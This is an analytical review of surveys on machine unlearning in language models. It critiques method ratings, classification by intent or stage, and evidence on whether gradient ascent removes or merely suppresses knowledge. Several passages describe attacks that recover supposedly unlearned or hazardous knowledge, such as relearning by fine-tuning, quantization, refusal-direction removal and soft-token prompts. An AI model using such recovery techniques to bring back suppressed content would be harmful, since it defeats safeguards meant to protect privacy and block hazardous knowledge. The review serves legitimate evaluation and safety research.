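Geng and colleagues end their review of the methods in the first version with a summary of the weaknesses of all ten:

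| Group | Kind of method | Weakness named in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Relabelling | Knowledge returns through relearning |
| Direct fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | Often damages utility |
| Direct fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Often damages utility |
| Direct fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Often damages utility and needs a good reward model |
| Localized modification | Representation engineering | More open to adversarial attack |
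| Localized modification | Locate-then-unlearn | Complex, and depends on precise localization |
| Auxiliary models | Task vectors | Imprecise about where knowledge is stored |
| Auxiliary models | Contrastive decoding | Leaves the knowledge in place and slows generation |
| Auxiliary models | Knowledge distillation | Knowledge returns through relearning |
| Input/output-based | Prompts, filters, corrupted inputs | Leaves the knowledge in place and slows generation |

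### Where the ratings come from

The May version has ratings for the same ten kinds of method. These are the ratings for five of them, which include the most widely tested methods:

| Kind of method | Utility preservation | Robust forgetting | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Low | High | High |
| Preference optimization | High | Medium | High |
| Representation engineering | High | Medium | Medium |
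| Locate-then-unlearn | High | High | Medium |
| Input/output-based | High | Low | High |

Geng and colleagues state that they ran no experiments, so their ratings must rest on the papers they cite and their own judgment. In the first version, they say they assessed the methods by "their principles and empirical findings". Principles alone are sometimes enough. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so "Low" is fair for robust forgetting by input/output-based methods, but most of the other ratings depend on measurements.

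**Gradient ascent.** The "High" rating for efficiency has the best support. Jang and colleagues estimated a computational saving over retraining in the millions, and Yao and colleagues also reported that the method needs little computation.

The "Low" rating for utility fits TOFU, where gradient ascent left models unusable after they unlearned 10 or 20 authors, but not some of the results in Jang and colleagues, which Geng and colleagues cite in the same row. When the model with 1.3 billion parameters unlearned 32 passages, its average accuracy on nine tasks went from 49.8% to 49.7%, while its dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 8.5. In the most extreme case, unlearning improved the largest model's accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 62.2% to 70.1%. A single rating can't show how the damage varies with the model's size, how much it has to forget and which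 ability the researchers test.

I would expect "High" for robust forgetting to mean that someone had tried hard to bring the knowledge back and failed.

Jang and colleagues tested extraction only by prompting. In one example, the share of a passage's ending that the model reproduced fell from 100% to about 3% after unlearning. They also found that passages stayed forgotten while the model unlearned further batches. Neither test involved training the model on other text.

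The "High" rating conflicts with evidence in the survey itself. In their section on evaluation, Geng and colleagues describe much harder tests, in which attackers can put related facts in the prompt, train the model further, store its weights with less precision, or remove the direction in its activations that produces refusals. They cite a study in which methods constrained to preserve utility left models with 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and with 83% after 4-bit quantization. They also cite *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), in which training a model unlearned by gradient ascent on harmless public text raised its score on forgotten content from 1.27 to 6.2 out of 10. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a similar recovery, from 0 to 78.2, compared with 78.9 before unlearning.

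It can be defended only in the narrow sense that a model too damaged to use is also hard to retrain. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied the same relearning attack to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on WMDP rose by 27 points for RMU but by about one point at most for gradient ascent and gradient difference, because those two models had already collapsed. Gradient ascent had multiplied the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by roughly a thousand.

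The table rates **preference optimization** "High" for utility, but the category includes at least two methods with different results. Geng and colleagues credit Maini and colleagues with pioneering DPO for unlearning, although the results Maini and colleagues reported are for refusal training. All four methods they tested reduced utility. With refusal training, utility dropped sharply and then gradually recovered while forget quality declined, so the rating would depend on when the developer stopped training. The "High" fits NPO better, since NPO kept most of the model's utility on TOFU when combined with a retain loss.

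That retain loss also makes the contrast with gradient ascent look larger than it is. In Fan and colleagues' results on TOFU, most of the difference between "Low" and "High" disappears when gradient ascent uses the same retain loss. NPO's main advantage there was in forget quality, yet Geng and colleagues rate preference optimization below gradient ascent on robust forgetting.

The lower rating of "medium" is a plausible guess for NPO, because forget quality doesn't measure what happens when someone changes the prompt or the weights. But the rating doesn't come from a test that gradient ascent passed and NPO failed.

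**Representation engineering.** Geng and colleagues distinguish general utility, such as scores on broad benchmarks, from localized utility, meaning finer changes on task-specific data, but their table has only one column for both. RMU's "High" rating is right for general utility, since the method lowered MMLU scores by only one or two points. But it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to the level of guessing on virology questions, which are close to the target.

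The "Medium" for robust forgetting is reasonable on its own, because RMU withstood one automated search for prompts but not fine-tuning. It makes little sense beside the "High" for gradient ascent. Researchers built RMU to remove hazardous knowledge, where attackers are an obvious concern, and tested it against attacks from the start. Jang and colleagues worried about people extracting memorized text with prompts. RMU may have the lower rating partly because it faced harder tests.

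The "Medium" rating for efficiency is also puzzling, because RMU updates weights in only three layers and Geng and colleagues didn't mark efficiency as a challenge for it in the first version.

Ataee and Triantafillou's results suggest a more basic problem with rating a method in isolation, which is that the same method can behave very differently in different models. They measured how much unlearning changed a model's sensitivity to its weights on the forget set, related text and ordinary text. On WMDP, RMU's changes were somewhat more concentrated on the forget set in the Llama models, at least as large on related text as on the forget set in Zephyr-7B, and close to zero in Qwen3-32B.

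**Locate-then-unlearn.** Geng and colleagues rate these methods "High" for both utility and robust forgetting, the most optimistic ratings in the five rows. They cite four studies: Wu and colleagues' search for privacy neurons, WAGLE, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and Hong and colleagues' work on disrupting vectors that encode a concept.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* gives a specific reason to expect robust forgetting, but that reason doesn't apply to all four methods. Wu and colleagues worked with BERT, which lost considerable utility as the forget set grew. Geng and colleagues say that this kind of method lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation. Lee and colleagues later found that randomly chosen weights worked about as well as localized ones.

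The "Medium" rating for efficiency is easier to accept, because a method that first has to find the knowledge usually takes more computation than one that starts training at once. Wu and colleagues' score requires 20 gradient calculations for a prompt before any unlearning begins, and WAGLE needs gradients on both the forget set and the retain set.

**Input/output-based methods.** The table rates these methods "High" for utility, which is right for a precise filter but not for some prompts. Thaker and colleagues' filter barely lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score, but their Harry Potter prompt badly damaged Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, and Pawelczyk and colleagues' prompts with wrong labels reduced accuracy on SQuAD. These results come from three models and three tests, so averaging them into one rating would be meaningless. Separate ratings for filters and prompts would be more useful.

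### Check marks that became ratings

The first version has check marks where the May version has ratings. Its columns are called C-Utility, C-Forget and C-Efficiency, which according to the caption denote "the challenges to solve". A check mark could therefore mean either that a method still has the problem or that the method was designed to solve it.

The accompanying text supports the first meaning. Gradient ascent and preference optimization both have a check mark for utility, and Geng and colleagues write that both often struggle with it. But the table lists preference optimization's main feature as "Better utility preservation", which seems to fit the second meaning. Both descriptions could be true if "better" means better than gradient ascent, since preference optimization could do less damage and still do too much.

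The May ratings don't fit either meaning consistently:

| Check mark in the first version | Rating in May | If the mark means a remaining problem | If the mark means a problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, utility | Low | Agrees | Conflicts |
| Preference optimization, utility | High | Conflicts | Agrees |
| Input/output-based, forgetting | Low | Agrees | Conflicts |
| Input/output-based, efficiency | High | Conflicts | Agrees |

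In about three months, Geng and colleagues went from saying that preference optimization struggles to preserve utility to saying that it preserves utility well. Their first version already cited the NPO paper, so the change may not reflect new evidence. Perhaps they first compared preference optimization with an undamaged model and later with gradient ascent.

For input/output-based methods, the likely explanation is that efficiency has two meanings. A prompt or filter needs little or no training, so setting it up takes little computation. It also adds work to every query, and slower generation is a criticism made in the first version. A company that handles one deletion request and millions of queries might prefer to fine-tune the model once, but a single efficiency rating can't help it decide.

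### Two reversed definitions

Gradient ascent, as Jang and colleagues use it, maximizes the negative log-likelihood, which is the ordinary prediction loss. In the May version, Geng and colleagues incorrectly write that gradient ascent minimizes it. Minimizing it would make the model memorize the text more firmly.

The mistake probably comes from a lost minus sign. Gradient ascent on a loss is the same as gradient descent on the negative of that loss, so the method minimizes the *negative* of the negative log-likelihood. Geng and colleagues stated this correctly in the first version, in both the text and the equation.

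The other reversed statement concerns TOFU's truth ratio, the probability of wrong answers divided by that of the right one. The May version says that a lower ratio means better forgetting. Suppose that the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.1 and the right answer has a probability of 0.6:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.17$$

The model clearly prefers the right answer. If unlearning reduces the right answer's probability to 0.1 and leaves the wrong ones alone, the ratio becomes

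$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{0.1}{0.1} = 1$$

The ratio rises when the model stops favouring the right answer, so Maini and colleagues label higher values as better on the forget set. A developer who followed the May version would instead choose the model that still favours the right answer.

A higher ratio is better only up to a point. If the right answer's probability fell to 0.02, the ratio would be 5, and the model would be giving the right answer unusually low probability, which a model without the knowledge would not be expected to do. This is why forget quality depends on how closely the ratios match a retrained model's rather than on how high they are.

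The confusion may come from how TOFU measures utility. For facts the model should keep, Maini and colleagues convert the ratio into a score of $\max(0, 1 - R_{\text{truth}})$. A ratio of 0.17 gives 0.83, and a ratio of 1 gives zero. Lower ratios are better for these facts because the model is supposed to know them.

The first version explains the truth ratio correctly but makes a different mistake about the statistical test that uses it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

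$$D = \sup_r \big|F_1(r) - F_2(r)\big|$$

$F_1(r)$ and $F_2(r)$ are the shares of questions on which each model's truth ratio is at most $r$. Geng and colleagues describe the test as comparing a model before and after unlearning, where a smaller gap means more success. Maini and colleagues actually compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. A method that left the model unchanged would get a perfect score under the survey's description, but the unchanged Llama-2-7B fails TOFU's test, with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ when there are 20 authors to forget.

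## Ren and colleagues, June 2025: removal or suppression

Geng and colleagues rated gradient ascent "High" for robust forgetting. Ren and colleagues come close to the opposite view in their survey, *SoK*, arguing that developers use gradient ascent to delete knowledge but the method only hides it. The best evidence supports this claim for facts a model learned in pretraining. It partly contradicts the claim for facts learned in fine-tuning, and one experiment Ren and colleagues rely on found no such effect for gradient ascent.

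### The two groups

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by their developers' goals. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set, or the trace left by training on it. Suppression-intended methods are meant to keep that knowledge out of the output, even if the model still holds it.

| Intention | Where the method acts | Methods |
|---|---|---|
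| Removal | Weights | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, subtracting task vectors |
| Suppression | Weights | Refusal training, training on wrong answers |
| Suppression | Input | Prompts, retrieval, corrupted embeddings |
| Suppression | Activations | RMU, added modules, pruning of selected neurons |
| Suppression | Output | Subtracting a helper model's logits, blocking words |

Like Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, they think that data protection law may demand removal, while blocking harmful knowledge may need only suppression.

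Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) made this distinction six months earlier, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, but with a different boundary. They limit removal to full retraining, methods like SISA that retrain part of the model, and approximations that come with a proof of similarity to a retrained model. They use "suppression" for methods that adjust a finished model to make some outputs less likely, so gradient ascent on a language model counts as suppression by their standard.

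Ren and colleagues' main argument has four steps:

1. Developers use gradient ascent to remove knowledge, by reversing the training that put it there.
2. No theory guarantees that this works in a language model.
3. Experiments suggest that the knowledge is still there afterwards.
4. Gradient ascent therefore does in practice what suppression methods do by design.

### Whose intention?

The opening step has a problem because an algorithm has no intention, and people use gradient ascent for different purposes. Yao and colleagues, whom the survey cites in its removal group, mainly wanted to stop bad output, which is much closer to suppression.

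*Position*, a paper on terminology by Yoon, Jun and No (2026), also groups methods by intent. It puts gradient ascent and NPO under "output likelihood suppression", whereas Ren and colleagues put them under removal. Neither classification is a factual error, because one is based on the method's intended result and the other on what the loss directly changes.

The survey's treatment of a close relative of gradient ascent, the inverted hinge loss, has a similar problem. For each token in a forget-set answer, the loss is

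$$1 + p(\text{right token}) - \max_{v}\, p(v)$$

where $v$ ranges over all the other tokens. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 and its closest rival 0.05, the loss is 1.85. If training changes these to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.7. Ren and colleagues class this as suppression because it raises a particular alternative, whereas gradient ascent doesn't tell the model what to output. That is a real difference between the losses, but it says little about purpose. Both make the right answer less likely, and a developer could use either in the hope of removing a fact.

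Grouping methods by intention can still help readers see what a paper claims, but it is less useful to a regulator, who needs to know what happened to the data.

### What theory says about gradient ascent

Ren and colleagues were right that no theory guarantees removal, and later theoretical work is more discouraging. Retraining minimizes only the loss on the retain set, $L_r$. Methods such as gradient difference also subtract a multiple, $\rho$, of the loss on the forget set, $L_f$. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) notes that this objective matches retraining only when $\rho$ is zero. If training started from the perfectly retrained model, the gradient of $L_r$ would be zero, but the gradient of $L_f$ usually wouldn't be, since some change to the weights would make the model predict the forget set even worse. Training would therefore move the weights away from those of the retrained model.

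*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes the failure of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. If a developer picks the forget set at random, a model retrained without it should perform about as well on it as on new data, so forcing performance down on the forget set also harms performance on new data. The paper shows that in logistic regression, alternating descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set can move a model progressively further from the retrained one. Its experiments on neural networks are consistent with this.

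In these results, the unlearned models fail to match the retrained model, but that doesn't mean they have kept the knowledge. Gradient ascent can also fail to match it by overshooting. A model that has collapsed into gibberish is far from a retrained one, whether or not any of the facts it was meant to forget remain in its weights. Ren and colleagues' definition of removal covers both the knowledge and the trace of training, so the two are easy to confuse.

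### Forget-set questions as a signal

According to Ren and colleagues, a model still recognizes forget-set material after unlearning by gradient ascent, and treats it as a signal to respond as if it had never learned the material. They trace this idea to *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks.

Thaker and colleagues combined two TOFU questions in a single prompt, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. A retrained model gave a made-up answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused the whole prompt, so it failed the second question too. Corrupted embeddings also did much worse on questions about authors to keep in this setting. In one example, the method made the opposite mistake, treating the whole prompt as harmless and answering both questions correctly.

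But Thaker and colleagues also tested gradient ascent, and its scores on the ordinary questions were "remarkably stable" when a forget-set question stood beside them, although they were lower to begin with. Thaker and colleagues ran it for only one pass through the forget set, so longer training might change the result. The experiment shows the signal effect in two methods that Ren and colleagues already class as suppression, but not in gradient ascent, the method they were trying to explain.

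In a second test, Thaker and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget texts. The right answer was still there, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better after the change. After RMU, accuracy fell by 28% overall and by nearly 30% in college biology, to near guessing. This is strong evidence of a signal effect, but like the first test, it covers only a suppression method.

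Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence about gradient-ascent methods in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*. Three of the survey's five authors also worked on this study. The researchers divided TOFU into questions to forget, questions to keep and questions left out of training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the first two sets, applied gradient difference or NPO, and then compared the models' internal representations of all three sets.

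Before unlearning, the three sets of questions overlapped. Afterwards, the questions to forget formed a separate cluster far from the others, while the never-seen questions stayed close to the ones to keep. A model that had simply lost its training on the questions to forget should treat them like the never-seen ones.

Ren, Dai and colleagues then combined forget-set questions with ordinary ones, for example asking where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote an invented book called *Watermelon on the Moon*. The representation of the combined prompt moved toward the forget-set cluster, and the models answered the ordinary questions less well. The signal effect therefore appears for gradient difference and NPO.

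They also found that the models with the most distinct clusters reproduced the least of the forgotten answers. That comparison covers only four models, though, and stronger training could have caused both effects.

The clusters are good evidence that the unlearned models differ from retrained ones, but weaker evidence that the unlearned models still contain the answers. A model can recognize a question about a book even if it no longer stores the author's name. Since the sets overlapped before unlearning, the separation must come from the unlearning itself, which trained the model on the forget set again with the opposite aim. In a sense, this training adds a new trace of the data, whether or not the old one remains.

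Ren and colleagues also argue from the form of the loss, which trains the model to increase its error whenever forget-set text is in the prompt and treats every token alike. On the sentence "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988", gradient ascent lowers the probability of "was born in" as well as the date. They cite Chang and Lee's finding that models keep more utility when the retain set has similar sentence patterns, presumably because training on those patterns repairs the damage to these harmless words. The argument explains why gradient ascent is clumsy, but it doesn't settle whether knowledge survives. Ordinary training also just raises or lowers the probability of certain words after certain prompts, and models acquire facts that way.

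### Bringing facts back with unrelated ones

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test for the answers themselves. They start with a strict definition of removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If a method really removes the date, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

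$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the model's weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one helps in guessing the other.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they approximated it with an experiment:

1. They collected facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of events in the 20th century.
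2. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, while limiting the loss of accuracy on other material to 5% of its original level.
3. They trained the unlearned model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others.

The test facts can't be inferred from the training facts, so if the model now answers the test questions well, it probably contained that knowledge all along. Deeb and Roger divided its accuracy by that of the original model after the same training and called the result the recovery rate. A low recovery rate suggests that unlearning removed the knowledge.

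For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method they tested, whether the facts came from historical dates, MMLU subjects or a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. Accuracy on the test facts still often came back without any retain loss, which turns gradient difference into plain gradient ascent, so the need to preserve utility doesn't explain the recovery.

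Deeb and Roger got a very different result when they fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birth years for invented people and then repeated the procedure.

| Method | Group in the survey | Recovery, pretraining facts | Recovery, fine-tuning facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Removal | At least 88% | Under 35% |
| Training on wrong answers | Suppression | At least 88% | Under 35% |
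| RMU | Suppression | At least 88% | High |

After the same training, a model that had never seen the birth years got at most 31.2% of them right. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what real removal would produce.

In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell to 35%, and training on some of them brought it back to 83% for the rest. The test can detect hidden birth years, at least in this artificial case, so its failure to find them after ordinary gradient difference is stronger evidence that they were removed. It isn't proof, because the test might miss facts that are each stored in a separate place. Deeb and Roger also tried only one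 set of fine-tuned facts.

This complicates the survey's conclusion that gradient ascent merely suppresses knowledge. That seems to be true of facts learned in pretraining. For facts learned in fine-tuning, gradient difference may well remove the answers, and so may training on wrong answers, which Ren and colleagues class as suppression. In these experiments, the source of the knowledge mattered more than the method's intended effect. The clusters that Ren, Dai and colleagues found are compatible with this, since they also used fine-tuned facts and tested whether the model recognized the questions, not whether the answers survived.

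Several other studies that Ren and colleagues cite also recovered supposedly unlearned content. More recently, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) concluded that existing methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the model's hidden representations.

### When recovery proves nothing

Some tests are powerful enough to "recover" a fact from any model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied one such test, which adds input vectors that match no real words and adjusts them until the model gives the desired answer. They applied it to TOFU models unlearned with seven methods and counted how many added vectors each answer required.

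Llama 2 needed an average of 3.34 added vectors to produce the answer after gradient ascent and 3.11 after NPO. A copy that was never trained on the invented authors needed 3.07, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant. One added vector even made a model print a chosen string of 150 random characters that it can't have memorized. The answer comes from the added vectors, so the test can't distinguish a model that has kept a fact from one that never had it.

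Ren and colleagues report this finding and call such results false positives, but they still list other studies that use the same kind of test as evidence against gradient ascent. Those studies deserve little weight on this question. Deeb and Roger's result is much stronger because they ran their test on a model without the knowledge, and its score stayed near chance.

### Whether removal is possible

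Ren and colleagues leave open whether anyone can truly remove data from a trained language model. They think removal may require new tools to trace which weights the data influenced and reverse those changes.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, from the same month, suggests a method that avoids tracing. The researchers first used standard methods to unlearn a skill, such as Korean or multiplication and division, but the models relearned it quickly. They then trained a new model with random weights to imitate the unlearned one. The new model didn't display the skill either, and it was substantially slower to learn it. It had started with no knowledge and learned only from a model that no longer displayed the skill. Good suppression can thus be a step toward removal, although the developer has to train another model.

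Newer fine-tuning methods may also do better than gradient ascent. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge unlearned with its method, JensUn++, did not return after further training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger used a harder test, in which they trained on some of the forgotten facts.

### Adapters and erasure

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. The developer freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

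$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

Ren and colleagues say that LoRA can't truly erase knowledge, whatever loss function is used, because the original weights stay frozen. If a weight matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter trains only 65,536 numbers and leaves the 16.8 million in $W$ unchanged.

That holds while the adapter is a separate file, because anyone with both files can recover the original model by leaving the adapter out. But a developer can also compute $W + BA$ once and release only the sum. The original $W$ is then no more available than after ordinary fine-tuning, which also adds a change to $W$. A low-rank change may be less able to erase knowledge than an unrestricted one, but that has to be tested by experiment and can't be inferred from the fact that $W$ was frozen during training.

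The claim also fits poorly with the rest of the grouping. Ren and colleagues count subtracting a task vector as removal, although it also adds a fixed change to the weights. And by classing gradient ascent as suppression whenever it uses LoRA, they replace intention with mechanism as their criterion. *K-Bench* (2026) avoids the difficulty by counting updates to either model or adapter weights as weight-based methods.

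The objection to adapters works better for the module that Ren, Dai and colleagues built on their own findings. It changes an activation $h$ to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g(h)\,\phi(h)$$

where $\phi$ is a small trained correction, and $g$ is a gate that is close to 1 for forget-set inputs and close to 0 for others. The gate's value depends on the input, so the developer can't fold it into a fixed weight matrix. The module takes up less than 0.05% of the model's size, and removing it restores the original model.

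### Is suppression enough?

Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for developers, and even preferable to removal, if the model doesn't reproduce the content under expected conditions of use. But they want removal to remain a central aim of research.

There is a good practical case for suppression. In most deployments the danger is that users will see the content, and Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing this is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. Suppression can also handle repeated requests better. Ren and colleagues calculate that if each round of unlearning reduces a model's utility by 3%, 20 rounds could reduce it by up to 45%, since $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. A system that looks up forbidden content in a database only needs a new entry for each request.

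Removal can even fail to deliver what the person asking for it wants. A model retrained without someone's phone number might still generate it, Bogen and colleagues point out, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. For a person who wants the information kept private, an output filter could be more useful than perfect removal of one record. (The filter, of course, has to contain some information about what it blocks.)

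Suppression is hardest to defend when the model has learned something more general from the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If the company later makes the model refuse the problems in that dataset, the model will pass a test based on those problems but may keep all of its improved mathematical ability, and the data's owner would have good reason to object. Poisoned training data raises the same issue, because refusing to repeat the examples doesn't undo the harmful behaviour the model learned from them.

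Bogen and colleagues think methods without a guarantee of removal probably won't satisfy a statute explicitly requiring that training data be removed, but suppression may be enough in other cases. Lawyers still disagree about how the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained models.

Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing hazardous knowledge, because making it very hard to reach could be enough. But they object that developers can't easily measure how hard it is to reach, and tend to overestimate the difficulty.

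Much depends on what counts as expected use. Ren and colleagues worry that unlearning could be weakened by later safety training, fine-tuning for a new task or storing the weights with less precision, all of which developers do routinely. Even a developer who never releases the weights would have to test again after each change to know that the suppressed content was still hidden.

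## Qiu and colleagues, October 2025: grouping by stage of use

A developer's intention can be hard to establish. Qiu and colleagues sort methods by something easier to check, which is the stage at which the method acts. Their survey covers more than 180 papers published since 2021 and has three main groups:

- **During training.** The developer organizes the original training so that removing data later takes less work. SISA is the best-known example.
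- **After training.** The developer alters a finished model, usually by training it further. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU belong here.
- **At inference.** The developer leaves the weights alone and changes the model's input or output while people are using it. Prompts, filters and logit corrections belong here.

Grouping methods by stage is practical because the stage limits which methods a developer can use. A company that uses someone else's model through an API, for example, can't change the weights, so it has to rely on inference-time methods.

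The stage doesn't determine how strong the guarantee is. Exact unlearning usually means retraining, but Muresanu and colleagues (2025) achieve a form of it at inference in *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*. Their method sorts a set of examples into clusters and builds each prompt from the examples nearest the cluster centres. They prove that deleting one example will very probably leave the clusters unchanged, so the developer has nothing to retrain. The guarantee covers only the examples used for prompts, not the model's training text.

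### How the weights change, and which ones

For methods that act after training, Qiu and colleagues ask two separate questions: how the method changes the weights, and which weights it changes. Most of these methods minimize a loss, which can measure three different things:

- **Text.** The loss depends on the probability of particular words, such as the answer to a forget-set question.
- **Output distributions.** The loss compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with a target set of probabilities.
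- **Activations.** The loss compares the model's internal activations with a target. RMU uses a random direction as its target, while LUNAR, a method from 2025, uses the region where activations lie when the model refuses a request.

Even within one of these groups, the choice of loss matters. The usual way to compare output distributions is the KL divergence, but some methods reverse it. If $q$ is the target distribution and $p$ is the model's, the two versions are

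$$\text{KL} = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose the model gives a secret word a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1, while the target gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The ordinary divergence is about 2.2 and the reverse is about 3.8. The reverse is larger because it weights each word by the model's own probability, so it rises sharply when the model gives a high probability to a word that the target makes very unlikely.

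Most methods also add a retain loss with a fixed multiplier, which Qiu and colleagues consider too crude to balance forgetting and retention well. One alternative is NGDiff, from *Unlearning as Multi-Task Optimization* (2024), which scales the two gradients to the same length:

$$g = \frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert} - \frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

Here $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the prediction loss on the retain set and the forget set, and training moves the weights a small step in the direction of $-g$. If the forget gradient were 50 times as long as the retain gradient, simply subtracting it would produce an update that was almost entirely about forgetting. Scaling gives the two gradients equal influence. Ren and colleagues explain that each update then lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. This follows from

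$$g\cdot g_r = \lVert g_r\rVert\,(1-\cos\varphi), \qquad g\cdot g_f = -\lVert g_f\rVert\,(1-\cos\varphi)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. It also exposes a limit. When the two gradients point the same way, $\cos\varphi = 1$ and the update is zero, so the method stops just where forgetting and retaining conflict most.

The question of which weights to change has its own set of answers:

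| Basis for the choice | Method | What the developer uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | MemFlex | Similarity in direction between the forget and retain gradients |
| Gradients | WAGLE | Product of the two gradients, weight by weight |
| Activations | Selective pruning | Four statistics on how each neuron responds to forget-set and retain-set text |
| Activations | FALCON | Mutual information, to find layers where the two kinds of knowledge overlap least |
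| Trial and error | RMU | A search over layers |
| Theory of where models store facts | LUNAR | One weight matrix in the MLP of a layer |

Qiu and colleagues call the choices in the last two rows "data-free" because the developer can make them without computing anything on the forget set. The term doesn't quite fit RMU, because a developer searching over layers has to run the unlearning at each candidate layer and test the result. That takes data and probably more computation than a single pass to collect gradients.

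They argue that separating the two questions allows a better-informed comparison of methods. For example, they discuss RMU's loss alongside other losses on activations, and its choice of layers alongside other ways of choosing weights. Groupings by technique or intention put RMU in a single category. Li, Geng and colleagues put it under localized modification, which describes where it acts, and Ren and colleagues put it under suppression, which describes what it is for. Neither label alone shows that a developer can use RMU's loss on other layers, or train the same layers with another loss.

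The separation also suits experiments like that of Lee, Hwang and colleagues, who found that random regions worked about as well as localized ones under the same loss. Qiu and colleagues don't cite that experiment, although it appeared five months before their survey and Ren and colleagues had already discussed it. They justify localization by citing earlier studies that associate knowledge with particular weights. Their account of how methods choose weights is clear, but it makes the choice seem more important than the evidence suggests.

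### Advantages and limits instead of a ranking

Qiu and colleagues describe the strengths and weaknesses of each group of methods rather than rating them. This avoids combining results from dissimilar experiments into a single score, but some of their claims are much better supported than others.

Qiu and colleagues say that losses on text or output distributions are often inefficient, because training has to work back through the whole model from its output. A loss on activations at layer 7 doesn't need the layers above it, so the argument makes sense in principle. But Li, Geng and colleagues rate gradient ascent above representation engineering on efficiency. Total compute also depends on how many steps a method needs and how much tuning it takes, and RMU needs a search for its layer. Qiu and colleagues also warn that differences in hardware make it hard to compare efficiency fairly across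 studies.

The claim that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning has weaker support. It rests on *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compares the two as general training methods, not as unlearning methods. Developers want forgetting to extend to reworded questions, but a method that generalizes broadly might also make the model forget neighbouring topics it should retain. Tests of reinforcement-learning methods for unlearning, such as *RULE* (2025), are more relevant evidence. The survey lists *RULE* among the work that uses MUSE and RWKU.

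**Gradient-based training.** Results also depend on the data, which a single rating for gradient ascent would not show. Qiu and colleagues cite Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), who compared typical training data with unusual data in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*. Models needed more gradient ascent to forget unusual data, but the results were better than for typical data, which they forgot faster but with a severe drop in utility.

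Updating only some weights can reduce computation and damage to the model. Methods that choose these weights by gradients or activations are slow on large datasets and work poorly when the developer has little data. They can also remove unrelated facts, because different questions can have the same answer. If a developer wants a model to forget that someone was born in Paris and picks the weights that most affect the word "Paris", the model may also forget the capital of France. A method called KLUE tries to prevent this by discounting weights that promote an answer regardless of the question.

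**Adding new parts.** Some methods freeze the model and train a small module or adapter for each unlearning request. Qiu and colleagues say these have "unparalleled advantages" over methods that choose which existing weights to change when requests keep arriving, because a new request doesn't have to change the parameters trained for an old one. In *Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (2023), Chen and Yang train an unlearning layer for each request and then merge the layers. According to Ren and colleagues, the merging uses linear regression and doesn't need the original training data. LOKA keeps several modules and trains a router to pick the relevant one for each prompt.

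Elsewhere in the survey, however, Qiu and colleagues conclude that current methods aren't ready for a sequence of requests. Both statements can be true, since a method can beat the alternatives and still not be good enough. But a developer who expects frequent requests should give more weight to the warning. The survey also cites the LUNAR paper for a weakness of the added parts, which is that anyone who can switch them off gets the original model back.

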